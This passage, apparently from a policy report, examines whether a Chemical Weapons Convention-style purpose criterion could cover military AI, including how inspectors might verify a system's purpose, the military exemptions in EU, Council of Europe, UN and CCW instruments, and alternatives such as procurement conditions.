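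To find out what the drone is for, inspectors would have to examine whether, after recognising a tank, it sends a position to an operator or steers itself towards the target. The wiring, the flight software and any mounting for an explosive charge would be better evidence of an attack role than the licences or the pictures.

A rough calculation shows how much the first two facts together could raise an inspector's suspicion. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 10% chance of a hidden attack programme, or odds of 1 to 9. If an order of this size is five times as likely in an attack programme as in a rescue programme, and retraining on vehicles is four times as likely, multiplying the odds by 5 and then by 4 gives 20 to 9, or about a 69% chance of an attack programme.

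That justifies an inspection but not an accusation, because the multipliers are guesses and the calculation treats the two facts as independent. They would not be independent if the army was running an ordinary scouting programme, which could explain both the extra licences and the vehicles. Even then, the declaration would be out of date, so the ministry would have broken a duty to record the system's purpose, but it would not necessarily have built anything forbidden.

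The supplier may have been in the best position to notice. Under BIS's guidance, an order that doesn't match the customer's needs is a red flag, so an American seller that knew about the 40 drones would have had to ask what the other licences were for.

### What inspectors could learn from computers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cover many of the methods researchers propose for checking compliance with AI agreements. Both concentrate on large-scale computing, which limits what the methods can reveal about a system's purpose.

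Accounting for computing power is the closest equivalent to weighing chemicals. Governments declare their AI chips, and sensors, such as those that measure electricity use, help check how heavily the chips have been used. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues estimate, 400 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four weeks. An inspector would know that somebody could have trained a large model, but not whether it was for forecasting storms or planning a military campaign.

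The military would have to reveal how many chips it has, roughly where they are and when they are busy. The timing might be the most sensitive, because a sudden rise in activity could warn an enemy of an operation. Revealing locations has precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

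Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier system designed mainly for declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Accounting for declared chips has the same weakness, especially for small detectors.

Inspectors at a data centre could count the machines, look for tampering and monitor the network. Chips training one large model exchange data constantly, while chips answering separate requests exchange much less, so inspectors could often tell training from use. That would not show what the system was for, though a direct cable to a drone command post would be a stronger hint. The army would have to show foreign inspectors the building's layout, power supply and connections, which could help a saboteur. If some of the computers were running nuclear weapon simulations, the army would also need a way to prove, without revealing the simulations,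 that those computers were not training AI.

Checking what leaves a site would achieve less for AI than for nuclear missiles. Under the first START treaty between Washington and Moscow, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and could search any vehicle big enough to hold a missile or another restricted item, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*. But someone can carry a trained model out of a data centre on a storage device that fits in a pocket.

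Training records could show what a model is for, at least if it is specialised. The developer keeps the data, the code and regular snapshots of the model as it learns. An inspector chooses two snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later snapshot. This makes it hard for a developer to claim that a tank detector was trained on pictures of weeds.

These records would also reveal the most army secrets. The army's pictures of enemy vehicles show how well its satellites and drones can see, and gaps in the collection show which vehicles it has never managed to photograph. A sealed computer could reveal less by reporting only whether more than, say, 5% of the labels were military. But even a complete record of the declared training would not cover a second, undeclared round that somebody ran over a weekend on an office computer.

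Tests of deployed models come closest to examining the system that soldiers use. An inspector could show the rescue model 500 pictures of people in water or snow and 500 of armoured vehicles. If it found 95% of the vehicles and only 40% of the people, the ministry's account of its purpose would look very weak. Good scores on both would not settle what the model is for, and a general-purpose AI model would usually do well on both.

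Inspectors would also have to know that the tested model was the one in the field, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate problem. They could compare the tested model's digital fingerprint with those of the files on a random sample of drones. If 10% of a large fleet carried a different model, checking 30 drones would miss it only about 4% of the time. The crew could still swap the file after the inspectors left. The army would also have to disclose test results that would show an enemy which camouflage defeats its software.

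The people who work on a system may be able to tell inspectors more about its purpose than any measurement of chips or files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on staff. A mechanic who has fitted explosive charges to a rescue drone knows what it is for without seeing any training data. But governments would be asked to protect people their own laws treat as having betrayed military secrets, and few armies would agree to that. An informant can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors would still need to look at the drone.

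## Could the criterion close the military exemptions?

Inspectors can test a claim about purpose only if some rule applies to the armed forces. Whether a general-purpose criterion could supply that rule depends on why each exemption exists, and better drafting would help with some obstacles far more than with others. The EU has little power over its members' security. The Council of Europe's members agreed to leave defence out of their AI convention. The UN gave its new AI bodies a civilian mandate, and any party to the CCW can block a decision by objecting.

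### The European Union lacks the power

The AI Act ranks below the Treaty on European Union, whose Article 4(2) leaves national security to the member states. If the EU deleted the military exemption and applied the Act to artillery software, any member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul the change and would probably win. A better definition of AI would not alter this. To give the EU this power, all 27 members would have to ratify a change to the treaty. The EU has a common defence policy, but governments generally decide on it unanimously and cannot use it to pass legislation.

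Wording could achieve more with the companies that supply armies. In *InsTiimi* (2012), a research centre of the Finnish armed forces had bought a turntable for electronic-warfare measurements without advertising the contract. The court held that when a product also has civilian uses, an army's plan to use it for military purposes is not enough to exempt the purchase from the normal rules. The product's characteristics must show that it was designed or substantially modified for military use. This requirement is close to the "type" half of the CWC's type-and-quantity test.

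The EU could put something similar into the AI Act. For example, a company could rely on the military exemption only if the system's training, capabilities and permissions fit an exclusively military purpose and the company had already filed a confidential record of that purpose. The Act would then cover each system by default, and the company would have to justify the exemption. If a company built face recognition for an army and later sold it to the police, regulators would already know that the system existed and what it was built for, and the army could keep using it.

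A change like this would need approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, but not a new treaty. Those governments would be voting to narrow their own exemption, which they did not change when they amended the Act in July 2026. Some would also object that even a confidential register shows outsiders what their armies are buying. Each defence ministry could keep its own register, which would address much of that objection but make the check less independent.

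National parliaments have more freedom because they can legislate for both the company and the army. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the countries it studied. South Korea's parliament, for instance, could replace the country's decree-based exemption with a purpose test, much as Britain applied the chemical criterion to its own soldiers and defence scientists in 1996. But Britain was carrying out a treaty that also bound its rivals, whereas a parliament acting alone on AI would have to persuade its generals to accept duties that their enemies did not share.

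### The Council of Europe's members chose their exclusion

Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, and while it does, a criterion elsewhere in the text would not apply to military uses. Any party may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only after the organisation's Committee of Ministers approves it and every party accepts it. One party could therefore preserve the exclusion by refusing. The convention also has to enter into force first, and so far only the EU has ratified it.

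The organisation's founding statute, which supplied the wording of the exclusion, does not seem to stop members from agreeing on human rights rules that affect soldiers, although they decided against doing so for AI. In 1950, a year after the statute, the same organisation produced the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds armies. The convention's court has ruled on air strikes, including Russia's bombing of the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt in 2000.

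Short of an amendment, the parties' conference can recommend how to interpret the convention once it is in force. It might recommend that a system count as a matter of national defence only if its features and actual use fit a defence purpose. Software that an army lent to border guards for checking tourists would then stay under the convention. Like the CWC members' decision on aerosols, this would clarify a boundary without creating inspections, and a government that disliked the interpretation could dispute it.

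### The UN can change its mandate but cannot bind anyone

The UN obstacle is the easiest to remove, at least formally. The General Assembly limited its scientific panel and global dialogue to the "non-military domain", and it could change those words with another vote, which no country would need to ratify. A criterion could let the panel study every AI system except those made solely for armed forces. A government would then have weaker grounds to object if the panel examined how a military cyber unit might use a commercial model.

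That would improve the panel's reports but impose no duty on any army. Governments also show little sign of wanting it, since the draft a UN committee approved in November, as EconoTimes reported, again dealt only with civilian uses.

The criterion fits more naturally in the UN's separate talks on military AI. According to UNODA, the resolution that set up the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva invited states to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", which is broad enough to include the criterion. Delegates held thirteen sessions in three days, on subjects from the meaning of "AI in the military domain" to nuclear weapons and cyber operations. They agreed they should meet again but reached no consensus on what should follow, according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026).

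Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most states there wanted a new UN process, and many saw a working group open to every UN member as the obvious choice. China also supported a new process. The United States did not attend. Russia did, and said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which any one state can block. American opposition had already kept that commission from meeting formally this year, so Just Security suspects that Russia made the proposal partly to cause trouble.

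The General Assembly could create a working group over American and Russian objections. It has adopted a resolution on military AI three years running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The group could draft a criterion and debate its permitted purposes, which nobody has done in an official forum. The result would bind only states that joined a later treaty based on it.

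### In the CCW, one state can strike out a word

Any party to the CCW can veto the wording of a criterion, as it can any other text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this worked at the November conference. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Supporters then retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

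According to Løvold, the proposal on the screen at about two on Saturday morning was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting rests partly on what delegates told him, but it is consistent with the vague mandate that the conference adopted.

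A criterion for all military AI would give a government like Russia's far more to strike out than a text on autonomous weapons did, and it would go beyond the mandate of the CCW talks. A state also doesn't need a veto to avoid being bound, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. It presumably wanted to prevent a standard that others might later use to judge its conduct.

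States can avoid the veto by negotiating outside the forum, as they did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Many might be willing to, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, though voting for a resolution commits them to much less than joining a treaty would.

### No agreed forbidden purpose

Even if governments overcame all these obstacles, the criterion would still lack the kind of agreement that makes it work in the CWC. States had agreed that armies must not use poison as a method of warfare, and the treaty's permitted purposes cover what that agreement did not prohibit. Without a similar agreement on AI, nobody could say which purposes to permit.

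States have no comparable agreement on military AI, regard most of it as legitimate, and disagree about what the main concern is. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

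AI also differs from poison in having no single harm that a treaty can name. Poison injures people by its chemical action, but software may guide a missile or schedule a dentist's appointment at an army base. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments promising "No industrialization". Governments of that period did try to control particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets and submarines, with mixed results.

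This objection defeats a direct copy of the CWC's rule. It is weaker against a narrower version, because governments did not agree about gas from the start either. In 1925, governments that promised not to use gas were still making it, and the full ban took another 68 years. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss various kinds of arms control. But AI is changing much faster than poison gas did, and armies may come to depend on it long before diplomats agree.

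### Banning a few purposes

One reply is to forbid a handful of purposes and leave the rest alone, as List A of the illustrative clause does. The best candidate is probably the launch of nuclear weapons without a human decision, which almost no government says it wants. The United States included a statement on human control in its 2022 nuclear policy, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

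Even so, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN. The votes show that a government can accept a limit for itself and still refuse to let others demand it, so they aren't evidence that these countries plan to let software control their missiles.

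The other purposes on List A would be harder. The United States and Russia already oppose a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. No forum is negotiating a ban on military surveillance of whole populations, and governments that already watch their people closely have little reason to propose one. A ban on disabling hospitals would be easier to agree on, but it would add little to existing law.

With so few purposes, the ban is really a short list, but it would still cover any software that served a listed purpose, including kinds nobody has invented yet. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers works this way. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success and point out that it refers to what a laser is for and sets no limit on its power. The example is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy case because armies have many other weapons for stopping a soldier.

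### Extending duties

The criterion could instead decide who has duties, such as the common duties in the illustrative clause. States would then not need to agree on a forbidden purpose first. A government that thinks target-recognition software is legitimate can still agree that someone should check whether it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers.

Duties of this kind may also survive a war better than bans do. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that reciprocity mattered most in whether armies obeyed the laws of war. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did the same. An army that gives up a useful weapon is worse off if its enemy keeps it. But testing software benefits an army even if its enemy doesn't do it, because untested software can fire on the army's own troops.

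That advantage shrinks when the duty takes time to fulfill. If an enemy changes its radio jamming every week, a drone unit has to update its software just as often. A month-long test would leave the unit with drones that no longer work, so its officers would either ignore the duty or claim a departure under List B. A treaty could allow a shorter test in wartime, followed by a fuller one later. But if armies used the short test for everything, the duty would have little effect.

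Duties alone would leave it to other law to prohibit terrible uses, and an army's records might even make such a use look respectable. Duties would close part of the gap left by laws such as the EU's AI Act, which also consist mainly of duties, but they would not give states an agreement on forbidden conduct like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Why armies gave up gas but want AI

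Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that success depends on whether arms control is desirable and feasible. They judge desirability by comparing a weapon's military value with how horrible people think it is. In their later article, they judge feasibility by whether the rule is clear, whether countries can follow it, whether they can check that others do, and how many countries must agree.

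Chemical and nuclear weapons show how much military value matters. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, yet the countries that have them won't give them up, while most of the world has renounced gas. Lamberth and Scharre explain this by the unique political power of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often when a weapon is "not especially valuable". Gas fits this explanation fairly well. Masks and protective suits reduce its effect on trained troops, the wind can blow it back, and an army that uses it has to fight in the same suits.

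Gas has always had some military value. Iraq used it against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and CS grenades can force soldiers out of trenches in Ukraine. States gave up a weapon of limited value when most of them had other ways to win battles.

AI is almost the opposite case. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson writes that its military use has moved from "experimental capability to operational reality", and Ukraine already relies on dozens of systems that use it. Much of this software horrifies nobody. For example, a program that predicts when a helicopter needs a new gearbox saves money and may save the crew's lives.

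Landmines suggest that governments can abandon even a clear ban when a weapon is militarily useful. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention. They had become more afraid of an invasion, though they still knew what mines do to civilians. If governments will return to a weapon they had renounced, they are unlikely to give up software they have just begun to depend on.

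AI also does badly on feasibility. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to sustain when many actors can get a technology and one side's cheating gives others a reason to cheat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change during negotiations. It suggests that it may be too early for limits and that governments could start with confidence-building measures, such as telling one another about their military AI research.

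Maas (2019) was somewhat more hopeful in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, which drew lessons from nuclear weapons. He argued that shared norms and organised groups of experts can slow the spread of a weapon. He also expected many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents that a promise of human control would not prevent, which is a good reason to require testing even in a treaty that bans some uses.

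Accidents can destroy an agreement as well as kill people. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities. According to Lamberth and Scharre, that restraint collapsed after German crews got lost in August 1940 and bombed central London by mistake. A drone that attacked people because of a software fault could have a similar effect, since the other side couldn't quickly tell whether the attack had been ordered.

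All this counts more against a single rule for all military AI than against limits on particular uses, because some uses are much more valuable than others. Leaders have little to gain from software that could start a nuclear war without them. Autonomous attacks on people are harder to restrict, but it may not be too late. According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones that can strike targets independently are already present in a few conflict zones but not yet in wide use. Software that recommends targets is the least promising of the three to restrict, because armies already use it and can say that an officer makes the decision.

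### Four alternatives

Governments could also pursue the same aims in other ways. The ratings below of each option's chances are judgments based on how governments have voted and what they have signed.

| Option | Coverage | Clarity | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower exemption in existing law | Suppliers, contractors and systems that move between army and police | Good, if the law tests the product's features | Fair in national law, lower in the EU |
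| A separate military instrument | Potentially all military AI | Depends on how much states must compromise | Fair for a voluntary text, low for a binding one with the major powers |
| Conditions on procurement | Whatever a government buys or funds | Good, because a contract can name the system | Good, since one government can act alone |
| A list combined with a criterion | All military AI, with inspection of listed systems | Good for listed systems, weaker for the rest | Low for now |

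#### A narrower exemption

A narrower exemption would most help civilians who encounter military software in their own country, for example when police borrow an army's cameras. It would do little for people in a war zone. Its main advantage is that existing regulators and courts could enforce it. A government that refuses to discuss its missiles might still accept that a surveillance company should keep proper records.

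#### A separate military instrument

An instrument written for armed forces could cover the targeting advice that both the AI Act and the CCW text leave out. States would have to choose between wide membership and strong rules. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might draw in the United States and Russia, because they could block anything they disliked. They used that power in November to remove most of the CCW mandate's content.

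The alternative is a treaty among willing states, like the landmine convention. It would probably leave out the armies with the most advanced AI, but it could still bind many of their allies and suppliers. Governments also have limited time for new talks. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The REAIM summits are also continuing, with a fourth due in Nairobi in April 2027. The United States has suspended its work on the political declaration it launched in 2023.

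#### Conditions on procurement

A defence ministry can refuse untested software without a treaty. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) treats suppliers as one source of risk. Argüello's *Executive Summary* recommends checks before purchase, auditable systems, incident reporting and secure disposal, and offers five questions to ask before signing a contract. A small country could use these to demand test results from its own terrain, where snow or dense forest may confuse a detector trained in the desert.

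The EU already applies a purpose rule to its own spending. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion over seven years, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for early warning and countermeasures. This kind of rule avoids the obstacle in Article 4(2) because it limits what the EU pays for without telling a member's army what to use.

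Procurement rules don't cover anything an army builds for itself, and the government that writes them can drop them. The Pentagon's order to accept "any lawful use" shows how quickly a new minister can reverse the terms. A small buyer may also have little choice of supplier, and Arguello warns that countries can become dependent when they import the software. Governments could strengthen their position by agreeing on the same contract terms, so that a supplier that refused those terms would lose more than one customer.

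#### A list combined with a criterion

The CWC's own structure would cover the most. A criterion would define the duties and the few forbidden purposes, and governments would have to declare the systems on a separate list and open them to inspection. The list could describe features that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because nobody can identify the software from outside.

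Armies would now strongly resist that ban, since small armed drones have become basic equipment in Ukraine. But instead of banning anything, a list for inspection might require each member to declare how many of its armed drones can finish an attack without a radio link, and to let inspectors examine a sample. The criterion would still apply to unlisted systems, so a supplier could not escape the duties by inventing a new kind of drone.

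Members of an AI treaty would need an easy way to update its list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members change the schedules without a full treaty amendment, but adding the Novichok agents was still slow. An AI treaty would need a faster procedure, such as a technical body whose changes took effect after 60 days unless a third of the members objected. Governments that insisted on a veto over the word "negotiate" would be unlikely to accept this procedure.
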